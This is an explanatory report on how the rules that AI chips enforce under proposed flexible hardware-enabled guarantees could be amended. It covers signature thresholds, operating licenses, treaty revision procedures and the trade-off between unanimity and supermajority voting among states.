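# How rules enforced by AI chips could be amended

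## Rules that AI chips enforce and how they are updated

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, which run for weeks or months in large data centers. Few firms can make these chips, and anyone with access to the machines can in principle count the calculations used to train a model. Governments have therefore begun to base rules on computing power. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them.

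Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are proposed security systems for AI chips that would check on the chip itself whether its use follows the rules and, if so configured, block any use that doesn't. "Flexible" means that authorized parties could change the rules on chips already in service. The concept comes from the researcher David Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops it and is the first part of a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

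The proposal starts from the premise that a government afraid of a rival will not restrain its own AI industry without assurance that the rival is doing the same. Ordinary inspection could give that assurance, but inspectors would also see military and commercial secrets. A neutral third party could inspect and report only the verdict, but it is hard to name one that both Washington and Beijing would trust. The proposal would use an auditable device instead.

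No international regime enforces rules through AI chips, so any claim about how states would amend such rules is an argument about designs. The closest evidence comes from treaties whose technical annexes governments amend.

### The device

In the design of Petrie and colleagues, an AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed enclosure. A smaller auxiliary processor beside the chip, called the guarantee processor, connects it to the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. It encrypts what leaves the enclosure and signs its own messages, so that guarantee processors in different machines can verify one another's messages and add up their measurements across a data center. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be open source so that engineers from a rival state can check it for back doors.

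When sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to break in, the device wipes its secret keys. Stricter versions also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This tamper response works separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the chip has to do. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the series, that if a chip only reports on its use, it is enough for tampering to leave traces, because a state could hardly open thousands of enclosures without someone noticing. If a chip must keep to a rule in future, the enclosure has to disable it before an intruder gets through, because an owner who intends to break the rule openly does not mind leaving traces.

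If it worked, verification by software alone would be cheaper than adding new hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, could in theory verify some statements about AI training without new hardware. But according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a paper from the think tank IFP, these proofs still require far too much computation at the scale of AI, and monitoring software is easy to subvert unless it runs on protected hardware.

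### An example: a limit on training compute

A chip might enforce a single rule, that it must not contribute to training any model that has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It can't apply this rule by monitoring only its own computation, because a large training run is spread over many thousands of chips, each of which seems to be doing routine multiplication. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for the guarantee processors to keep a shared count of the FLOP used.

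Each chip starts with a power cycle that clears its memory, and its guarantee processor opens a log with a new session number and a count of zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor first sends its whole log. The receiving processor copies any sessions missing from its own log and, for sessions already there, keeps the higher count. Keeping a separate entry for each session prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and passes the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. A single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000, while the separate entries add up to the correct 3,000. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips already exchange. The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would bring the sum above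 10²⁶.

A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping training just short of it, saving the partly trained model and loading it again as if it were new outside data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that either an auditor should confirm where outside data came from or the data should be held for a time before it enters the system. They estimate that with a three-month wait, a developer who chained runs this way would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

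The limit and the waiting time are parameters, which are numbers in the ruleset (the rules a guarantee processor currently enforces). Both are based on guesses about which training runs are dangerous and how people will cheat, and these guesses quickly go out of date. Ansari cites evidence that the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months, while better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Someone therefore has to be able to change the parameters on chips already running, but the chips' owner must not be able to do so alone.

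### Signatures, versions and licenses

The tool for this is the digital signature. A signer holds two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a short code, the signature, from a file. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. If a single character of the file changes, the signature no longer matches.

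Many devices, including Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, already have a feature called Secure Boot, which lets them start only with firmware (the low-level software that runs a device's components) that the manufacturer has signed. In a flexHEG, several states or blocs would replace the manufacturer as approvers, and their public keys would be stored in the guarantee processor during assembly. An update would then be a signed file that changes the firmware, the ruleset, a parameter or the list of approvers.

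A file's signatures remain valid even after a newer file replaces it. If the approvers lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, an owner who preferred the old limit could reinstall the old file. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version number in secure memory and rejecting older files.

Other parties also need to know which version of the ruleset a chip is running. They can learn this through attestation, in which the chip produces a statement about its own state and signs it with a private key that never leaves the enclosure. The statement might give only the ruleset version, or confirm that a certain model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing how much less.

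Attestation and rollback protection are not enough if installation is voluntary. The third part of the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a state that quietly delays a stricter update until everyone else has installed it. The others cannot revert to the old version, so for a while only that state can train above the new limit.

One way to make owners install updates promptly is the operating license, a time-limited signed permission without which the chip refuses some or all work. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely is to let its permission expire. Petrie and Aarne add that each license can specify a minimum version number, so that a chip with an older ruleset stops. The license can arrive by any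 route, including a disk carried into a data center with no internet connection. If licenses last three months, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licenses reduce that delay but make more work for operators. Updates can also have an expiry date, after which the chip locks down or falls back to a simpler baseline ruleset.

An authority that issues licenses chip by chip can single out one company or country, whereas a general rule such as the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP applies to every chip.

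### The signature check, step by step

Petrie and Aarne write the test for a new update as a short program for k-of-n approval, where an update is valid once k of the n authorized approvers have signed it. The program takes the update file, a list of signatures labeled with the signers' names, a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number k. It then works as follows.

1. It computes a hash of the file, a fixed-length fingerprint that comes out differently if anything in the file changes.
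2. It takes the signatures one at a time and skips any whose signer is not on the authorized list.
3. It skips any signer whose valid signature it has already counted.
4. It tests each remaining signature against the hash with that signer's public key and, if the signature is good, adds the signer to the count.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

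For example, if there are five approvers, A to E, and k is four, a file that lowers the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP needs valid signatures from four of them. Suppose seven signatures arrive. A, B, C and E have each provided a valid one. A second signature from B doesn't count, and neither does one from a chip company that is not on the list of approvers. D's signature is invalid because D signed an earlier draft with a less strict limit, so it doesn't match the hash of this file. With four valid signatures, the guarantee processors accept the update, including those in D's data centers, even though D never agreed to the final text.

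The program counts only valid signatures, so a refusal, an abstention and a signature lost in transit all leave the count one lower. Approvers sign an exact file, so they cannot accept a new limit with reservations, as countries sometimes can with a treaty. The program also does not check the content of an update, so a ruleset that slowed down one country's chips would pass on the same terms as a repair to a faulty counter. An update can also change k or the list of approvers, which lets the current approvers decide who will approve later rules.

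An approver could also sign a file secretly. It can prove that it signed a file by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign some other file is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the approver's private key.

The cryptography is probably the hardest part of the system to break, so an attacker with physical access to the chip would target the processor that checks the signature. In one known attack on Secure Boot, the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the check, which can make an invalid signature pass. To counter this, designers can have the processor repeat the important steps, or install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result.

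### Chips that report and chips that refuse

The same hardware can support two different kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips measure and attest to how they are used, and states enforce the limits. A developer that trains a model on 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP can show a signed statement that it stayed under the limit. The chips don't stop a developer from going over the limit, but its government then cannot produce the evidence that other states expect. Those states may retaliate, most likely by dropping their own restraint. In a ruleset-based agreement, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden operations even if the chip's owner or the owner's government wants to run them.

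*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a mixed approach, in which chips might block the most dangerous kinds of training while states share test results for powerful models whose safety no program can judge automatically. Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and lets others verify the lock.

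An amendment's effect on a state that dislikes it depends on which agreement is in force. State D, for example, did not sign the lower limit. Under a verification-based agreement, D can leave the old version on its chips. Its attestations will show this, and D may face sanctions or lose trust, but its machines will keep working as D wishes. The amendment has changed what others expect of D. Under binding commitments, too, only D can tighten the rules on its chips.

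Under a ruleset-based agreement with four-of-five approval, D's chips will soon need a license that only the new version satisfies. If D does not install the new limit, its data centers will stop. Once it does, its own engineers cannot remove the limit. An ordinary treaty amendment affects a factory or laboratory only after a government passes a law or issues an order, and the government can stall or decline. Under the ruleset-based agreement, anyone who can assemble k signatures, in this case four, can directly change what other states' computers are able to do, even on territory where the signers have no police, courts or inspectors.

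D can then only attack the enclosures physically or find chips without guarantee processors. States that can produce chips could leave gradually by building unrestricted ones, which would give the others time to react. According to the third part, no single state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

Requiring all five signatures would protect D, but it would also let D block changes that everyone else wants. In the worst case described in the third part, a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign any change, leaving only the other states bound.

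Despite these dangers, chips that enforce rules are attractive mainly because no government can abandon the rules quickly, which gives a weaker state some assurance that a stronger one will remain bound by them. The rules also continue to apply to smuggled chips, and authorities need to know less about who owns which chips.

Even so, the third part leans towards verification, because a state that catches a rival cheating can drop its own restraint at once, whereas a state with locked chips would first have to work out how to unlock them. A simple model of two rival blocs underlies this judgment. If each bloc values winning an AI race at about one and a half times the present balance of power, and the first to defect has at most a 75 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race could be enough to keep both in the agreement. Those figures are assumptions,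 and the ranking of the two designs depends mostly on how fast a betrayed state could respond. Locked chips would be the safer choice if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but the third part does not treat that as plausible at present.

Dalrymple originally proposed a pure ruleset, in which chips enforce agreed rules automatically, send nothing back to any authority, and limit what future rules may contain. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, widened the definition after concluding that early devices could not achieve this. For instance, a chip used to search software for weaknesses cannot detect whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

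### The state of the technology in 2026

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based mechanisms in April 2026 and sorted them into four grades, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Counting FLOP on the chip, producing flexHEG attestations and enforcing licenses in hardware are all in the third grade, "requires R&D", which covers technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Multiparty cryptographic control, in which a training run can begin only after several parties have signed, is graded "speculative". Ansari found no prototype of it and lists open questions about who keeps the keys, how to choose the signatories and what happens when one does not respond. Ansari did not grade k-of-n approval of updates separately, but the same questions apply to it.

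Some of the hardware needed to enforce rules on AI chips already exists. The H100 has performance counters that track FLOP and attestation features built for cloud security, although its makers did not design these to withstand an owner with a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of power use. Tamper-responsive enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades, and at the time of Petrie and Aarne's report, four devices on sale held the top rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard. An AI chip is harder to seal because it may give off 1,200 watts of heat, and Petrie and Aarne think a determined state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. Ansari therefore proposes a lower standard, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material, which allows for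 attacks being possible as long as they leave evidence.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build the system into their designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Parts added to existing machines might be ready in two to four years if they fit easily. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which looks unachievable for anything built into the chip itself.

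In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. They designed circuits that slow AI work by restricting a chip's access to its own memory, and tested them in a software simulation of an older Nvidia chip. In the best cases, the circuits slowed the work by about 80 percent. A trusted authority could trigger the slowdown with a cryptographically validated signal, but the design does not specify who that authority should be.

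## What can be changed, and who may propose it

Lowering the limit on training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP changes one number in the file that approvers sign. The limit also appears in the treaty, in the program that enforces it and in the rules about what developers must report. Some of these would have to change too, and states may want wider consent for some changes than for others.

A draft treaty helps to show where the limits on amendment might be set. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, to prevent AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. Their draft relies mainly on inspectors, although chips could do some of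 the checking later.

### One change, six layers

States could lower the limit without changing the treaty's purpose, as long as the lower limit serves the aim they agreed to. To lower it for another reason, such as protecting jobs, or to let a new body set it, they would have to reopen the treaty.

**The written rule.** If the treaty bans training "with more than 10²⁶ FLOP", states have to rewrite the ban to change that limit. Scher and colleagues avoid this by banning training above a "Strict Threshold" in one article and giving the threshold's value in another.

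**The code.** If the program reads the limit from a separate file, the code can stay as it is, but lowering the limit may create cases that the programmers didn't foresee. Suppose a developer lawfully trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old limit. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a log of the FLOP used to train the model can travel with it. That total is now five times the new limit, so a guarantee processor that only compares the two numbers might block any further work with the model, even running it for customers. Scher and colleagues have a separate rule for models that predate the treaty, which developers may train further with up to 10²³ FLOP. A chip would need extra code to apply such a rule.

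**The parameter.** The wait for outside data slows developers who chain runs together, and a lower limit would slow them further. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, reaching 10²⁷ would take 100 runs and, at three months each, 300 months instead of 30. Negotiators could keep the total at 30 months by cutting the wait to about nine days, so a state that disliked the lower limit might ask for a shorter wait in return.

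**Reporting duties.** Scher and colleagues would require governments to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, along with its code, data and estimated size. Because their ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would see every permitted run between those two thresholds. If a chip agreement required reports from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards and then lowered its ban to 10²⁵, there would be no lawful runs left to report. To keep receiving reports, states would have to lower the reporting threshold too, and some developers would have to report for the first time.

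**The list of approvers.** A new limit leaves this list alone, although an update that rewrites the list is a possible route to capture.

### Different numbers of signatures

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority of signatures, while a smaller majority could change a parameter within a set range. They don't give numbers, so the table below is only an illustration. It assumes five approvers and an agreed range for the limit of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

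| Change | Example | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter within its range | The limit falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| A parameter outside its range | The limit falls to 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| The code | The chips count operations in a new number format | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| The ranges, the signature requirements or the list of approvers | A sixth approver joins | 5 of 5 | 1 |

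The table omits the treaty's wording and the duty to report because chips don't check them. States would change both through ordinary diplomacy.

The guarantee processor has to determine which row applies. For a parameter this is easy, because it can compare the new number with the stored range and require three or four signatures accordingly. It can't reliably predict what new code will do, so every code change needs four signatures, however small the approvers believe it to be.

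That creates a problem for the last row, because the program that counts signatures is itself code. If four approvers can replace all the code, they can replace the part that requires five signatures. Designers would have to keep this part separate and allow only a unanimous update to change it. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about promises never to install certain kinds of update, which would require a part of the logic that nobody can modify.

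Each parameter needs its own range, with a fixed minimum and maximum. If three approvers could instead halve the compute limit whenever they liked, four halvings would take it from 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If only the compute limit had a range, they could raise the waiting time for outside data to a hundred years, which would stop most training as effectively as lowering the compute limit.

### Repairs that change what chips allow

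According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, approvers will need to patch the firmware even when nobody wants new rules, to keep it true to the "spirit of the rules" they agreed on earlier. Such a patch can still stop somebody's work.

If the chips failed to count some calculations in an 8-bit number format, a developer could be partway through a run that the chips record as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but that has really used 1.2 × 10²⁶. Fixing the error wouldn't change the treaty's text, but it would end the run. The developer's government could argue that it had accepted the limit as the chips measured it, and other governments could reply that the run was illegal all along.

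If bug fixes needed fewer signatures, approvers would have a reason to describe disputed changes as bug fixes, and the processor cannot check the description. With the full requirement, though, a state that benefits from a flaw can help block its repair. A compromise that let three signatures install a repair for a few weeks, while the approvers argue about it, would also let three states run almost any code on everyone's chips during that time. It seems safer to keep one requirement for all code and to put as many foreseeable adjustments as possible into parameters.

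*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes firmware that could forbid listed uses, such as training across more than 16 chips, or permit only listed ones, such as training models that an international authority has cleared. Adding an entry makes the rules stricter if the list is of forbidden uses, but relaxes them if it is of approved uses. Scher and colleagues include a list of approved AI techniques for all training above 10²² FLOP. Removing one technique from that list could end a line of research without changing any threshold. Approvers who set signature requirements by file type would therefore miss some of the most important changes.

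### The revision article of Scher and colleagues

The draft treaty has two governing bodies. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the technical work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall.

Under Article XIV, the Technical Body may change specific definitions and methods of implementation, including those for training limits and chip monitoring, but any Council member can veto a change. Revisions to the articles themselves are amendments, and any fundamental change to the articles' purposes or to the governing bodies requires an amendment.

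Only the Council can propose an amendment. Any party can recommend one through the Director-General, and the Council must consider it but can reject it. When the Council proposes an amendment, it must send the text to all parties and explain its reasons and the expected effects, but the other parties don't vote. The amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus. While the United States and China are the Council's only members, they could therefore rewrite the treaty for everyone, and a party that objected would have little choice but to accept the new text or withdraw.

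Lowering the Strict Threshold would not need an amendment, even though the articles state its value. The Technical Body would start the process, but it is somewhat unclear whether the Council must then approve the change or can only veto it. Under Article III, the Technical Body "proposes" technical changes, while under Article XIV it may make them, subject to veto. If approval is required, either Council member could block a change by staying silent, whereas under a veto rule the change would pass. Rival governments often find it easier to stay silent than to agree in public, so a final treaty would have to settle which rule applies.

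In an emergency, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can block approval. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether the Director-General could then make the same change again.

This is a large power for one official. The draft treats unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and allows states to respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The Director-General could bring a previously lawful project into that category by lowering a limit. On flexHEGs, however, the emergency power might achieve little. If operating licenses last three months, a 30-day change could expire before many chips had to install it.

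The Council must also hold a review conference every three years after the treaty enters into force. All parties receive an invitation, which gives smaller states a place to complain, but Article XIV doesn't give the conference any power to adopt changes. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, whose members have never amended it but meet every five years and adapt it by consensus. They chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and they concede that even three years may be too long.

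Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that supports that concession, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. If this continued, 10²⁴ FLOP would produce as much capability at the first conference as 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP did when the treaty began. The draft restricts AI research partly to slow this trend, but the thresholds would probably still have to change between conferences. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing language from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

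### Who should be able to propose a change

The program that checks signatures doesn't record who wrote an update, so anyone could write one and ask the approvers to sign it. The treaty would have to set any limit on who may propose updates, through a rule about which drafts the approvers will consider.

The right to propose changes matters even when several states must approve every change. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and four of five states must sign to change it. States A, B and C want 10²⁵, D wants 3 × 10²⁵, and E wants no change. Each state will sign any proposed limit that is closer to its preferred limit, measured as a ratio, than 10²⁶ is.

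If only A can make a proposal, it can propose a limit of 10²⁵ and get D's signature, because D considers that figure three times too low but the present one more than three times too high. If only D can propose, it can offer 3 × 10²⁵, and A, B and C will sign because they prefer it to no change. If only E can propose, the limit stays at 10²⁶. The approvers and their preferences are the same in each case, but the resulting limit varies tenfold. Real negotiators can bargain and refuse a first offer, which weakens the effect, but they need some way to make a counterproposal.

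Whoever prepares the file can also combine changes. If one signed file contains both an urgent security repair and a new restriction, an approver who wants the repair but not the restriction has to accept both or reject both. A treaty could reduce this pressure by letting any approver demand separate files.

If any state may propose changes, the smaller ones can at least force a discussion. But few governments have engineers who could write firmware for an advanced AI chip, and too many drafts would slow down urgent work. A small council is quicker, and its members can avoid wasting time on changes that one of them will certainly veto. However, it can also keep a subject off the agenda for years, as the Council in Scher and colleagues' draft could by ignoring recommendations.

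A technical secretariat would have the best information. In the same draft, the Technical Body sees the code and data of every reported run and can test the resulting models. It must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, while officials from other parties may receive only a summary of the test results. Those parties would have to judge its proposals with much less evidence. The Director-General also depends on the Council for the job, so may hesitate to propose anything that a Council member dislikes.

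Chip makers know their hardware best and may be the first to discover a flaw. Petrie and Aarne expect that firmware changes on existing chips would need substantial help from the designers, because the designs are secret. A company could therefore hold up a proposal by not writing the code, even if the treaty gave it no formal role. It might also write a repair that suited its own chips better than a competitor's. An open-source guarantee processor would reduce this dependence because other engineers could write updates for it.

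These differences suggest that the right to propose changes should vary by layer. Any approver could propose a new value for a parameter, since that takes no engineering. A secretariat could propose changes to code, provided that a few states acting together could require it to draft a change they wanted.

### Matching the code to the treaty

Before chips can enforce a sentence that negotiators have agreed on, engineers have to turn it into a precise specification, write source code that meets the specification and compile the code into a binary, the machine-readable file that the chips run. The approvers' signatures show that they accepted the binary, but not that it does what the treaty requires.

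Even a limit on FLOP leaves room for mistakes. Scher and colleagues count operations either as they are or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If equivalence depends on the number of bits, a thousand 32-bit operations count as two thousand, but a chip that simply adds up operations would record only one thousand.

The definition of training is harder to translate. In the draft treaty, it covers any process that optimizes a model's internal settings, including large searches for the best way to train. Petrie and Aarne's counter follows the data instead. It would count the work of another model that writes practice examples, which the treaty's definition arguably leaves out. It could also miss the trial runs in such a search if an engineer reads the results off a screen and types the best settings into a new run, because Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of outside data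 enter without an explanation.

Some rules have no exact test. To enforce a ban on a certain kind of training, a chip might need a classifier that estimates the type of work from power use, memory patterns and network traffic. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a classifier can block lawful work and miss forbidden work, depending on its tuning. Updating the classifier therefore changes the rule in practice. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running improved classifiers over old logs to find earlier violations, so an update could change whether work finished months before counts as a violation. Petrie and colleagues expect early devices to support only simpler rules, which would keep these problems smaller at first.

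Someone would have to certify that the code matches the written rule. The Technical Body in the draft treaty has divisions for both technical reviews and legal compliance, so it would have the right mix of staff. But it would also propose many of the changes, so it would be checking its own work. Each approver could instead have its own lawyers and engineers examine the specification, compile the published source code and confirm that they get exactly the same binary. Its signature would then show that it had checked the update as well as consented to it politically, but each update would take longer.

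*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes two ways to build trust in the device that could also help with rule changes. States could review a design together and require a justification for every choice. Alternatively, rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the outputs differed. If two teams separately wrote code from the same treaty sentence, test runs could reveal an ambiguity before any chip used the code. Both methods work best when everyone can read the code. Classifiers are a problem because a developer who knows how one works can disguise forbidden training, but a state that can't inspect it has little reason to sign.

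Human inspectors can deal with some ambiguities as they arise. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each training run above 10²² FLOP in person, and they can discuss an unclear case with the developer. The draft also gives a state five days to explain itself after another party raises a concern, which is fast for a treaty. But a chip applies its code even when every government agrees that the code is wrong, so a developer whose lawful run the chips have blocked would still have to wait for the approvers to sign a corrected file.

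## Unanimity, supermajorities and vetoes

If every approver must sign a correction to faulty code, one government can delay the correction indefinitely. If fewer signatures are enough, the correction will probably arrive sooner, but some states can change the rules against the will of others.

### The argument for unanimity

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie start with approver consensus, which requires every approver to sign every update. They assume that the list of approvers is short and consists of major states, or groups of states, with enough bargaining power to get on it.

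1. No clear technical mechanism can ensure that a ruleset treats all states neutrally, so protection against abusive rules has to come from the approvers.
2. If every approver must sign, each can refuse a rule designed to harm it. New rules pass only when all approvers agree that the risk justifies them.
3. A larger and more varied list strengthens this protection, because more interests have a veto.
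4. A new restriction also needs the signature of whichever approver worries least about the risk. The longer the list, the more tolerant of risk that approver is likely to be.
5. Every additional approver slows negotiation, while AI changes quickly.

Unanimity protects only the states on the list of approvers. Five approvers could all agree on a rule that harms a sixth country, which could not block it because its signature is not required.

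Under unanimity, the most risk-tolerant approver's power depends on the rule already in force. In the earlier example, E alone wants no change and can keep the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the chips had shipped with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, A could have kept it there no matter how strongly D and E argued for a higher one. Because unanimity favors whoever likes the current rule, states would probably bargain harder over the first ruleset than over any later update.

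Each additional government that must approve an amendment makes delay more likely. If each government independently has an even chance of finishing its review within a month, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 8 with three governments and 1 in 32 with five.

### Letting some approvers refuse

The main alternative is k-of-n approval, which lets an update pass despite a few refusals. Aarne and Petrie add that states could have different numbers of votes, and that a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for itself.

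One argument for k-of-n approval is that no single government can block a repair or demand concessions in return for signing. Another is that a large majority could restrain a state that was using AI to become dangerously powerful. Under unanimity, that state would veto the restraint. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept k-of-n approval if they were unsure which of them would one day need to be restrained. But they may not be that unsure, since governments already have a fair idea of who leads in AI.

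Aarne and Petrie respond to the case for k-of-n approval by pointing out that some approvers could collude against another. Under a four-of-five rule, states A, B, C and E could sign a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in D, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to force D to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to insist on a blocking share, meaning enough votes to stop any update by itself, which is in effect a veto.

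If an update needs k of n votes, a party must hold at least n − k + 1 of them to block it alone. If that party refuses to sign, at most k − 1 votes remain, one short of the threshold. When four of five votes are needed, the blocking share is two. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking share as "at least n-k", which is one too low. Under unanimity, where k equals n, their formula would let a party with no votes block an update.

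A major state with only one vote could get the same protection if the rule required its signature by name. This is roughly how the United Nations Security Council works, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. A guarantee processor, however, checks only whether a signature is present, so an approver whose signature was required would have to either endorse the update or block it.

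### What states have accepted elsewhere

The record of other international bodies gives some support to the prediction that major states would demand vetoes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reviews that record for a research group concerned with advanced AI. This informal note took about 20 hours, and much of its information came from conversations with language models, so it is better evidence for broad patterns than for details.

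The note takes its main theoretical idea from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who argue that requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach but makes outvoted states less likely to be exploited. They expect groups with similar interests to accept smaller majorities, which suggests a strict rule for rivals such as the United States and China.

Early international organizations required unanimity because governments thought a decision imposed on an unwilling state would violate its sovereignty. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to use majority votes because unanimity was impractical, their powers were narrow, and they tended to employ experts, who accepted defeat more readily than diplomats. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45 percent of intergovernmental organizations used majority voting and 35 percent used unanimity.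 Most of the rest gave members unequal votes.

In a dataset of about 300 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005, Blake and Payton found that small organizations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. NATO requires it, and ITER, the fusion energy project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, requires it for its budget, new members and amendments.

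The International Atomic Energy Agency is an exception, since it decides by simple and two-thirds majorities. But its votes do not directly switch off reactors, while a signed ruleset can stop a data center. Updates to AI chips are technical, like the decisions of a technical union, but their consequences are more like those of a security alliance's decisions. If governments focused mainly on the consequences, they would want vetoes.

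These cases are better evidence of which rules states were willing to join under than of how well the rules worked. Forethought also cites a survey in which people working at international organizations rated those organizations' problem-solving lower where decisions required consensus.

### The odds of passing an update

To compare the drawbacks of each rule, suppose that each approver independently signs a sound update with probability 0.9 and an abusive one with probability 0.2. Both figures are invented.

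| Rule | Chance that a sound update passes | Chance that an abusive update passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.59 | 0.0003 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.92 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

If each approver supports 90 percent of sound updates, the chance that a sound update passes under unanimity is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of approvers. Ten approvers would together pass only about a third of sound updates. Under a four-of-five rule, a sound update passes if all five approvers sign (probability 0.59) or exactly one refuses (0.33), for a total of 0.92. Four of five also looks slightly safer than three of three against abusive updates, while passing many more sound ones.

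Real approvers wouldn't decide independently, however, because they would read the same test results and allies would often vote together. Suppose that A, B and C form one bloc and D and E another, and that each bloc votes as a unit, independently of the other, with a 0.9 chance of signing. Unanimity then passes a sound update with probability 0.81, because both blocs have to sign. A four-of-five rule gives the same probability, because the larger bloc has only three signatures, so allowing one refusal no longer helps sound updates pass.

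The figures for abusive updates are even less reliable. If an update harms D and benefits the other four, those four will all sign it for the same reason. A four-of-five rule therefore lets it through almost every time, while a unanimity rule stops it as long as D pays attention.

Requiring unanimity can also change how approvers behave. Because every signature is essential, a government that likes an update may still refuse to sign in order to win a concession, which lowers its chance of approving below 0.9. But negotiators can redraft a rejected file until everyone accepts it, which makes it more likely to pass eventually, though this takes time. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how fast the odds fall as the list of approvers grows than for predicting how often real updates would pass.

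### One key for many small states

A short list of powerful approvers gives other countries little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one collective approver.

The bloc could do this with a threshold signature scheme, in which several parties each hold a share of one private key. *Thetacrypt* (2025), a paper on software for such schemes, describes how they work. A setup phase first distributes the shares. A large enough group can then produce a signature together, while any smaller group learns nothing about the key. Ideally, the signature is identical to one made with an ordinary key, so a guarantee processor could check it without special code. The American standards agency NIST is standardizing such schemes.

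Twenty small states could, for example, divide a key so that any fourteen of them can sign. By the formula above, any seven could block the bloc's signature by refusing to sign. If the bloc joined the five major approvers and all six had to agree, seven small states could stop a worldwide rule, although none could do so alone. If only five of the six had to agree, the seven states would also need a major approver to refuse.

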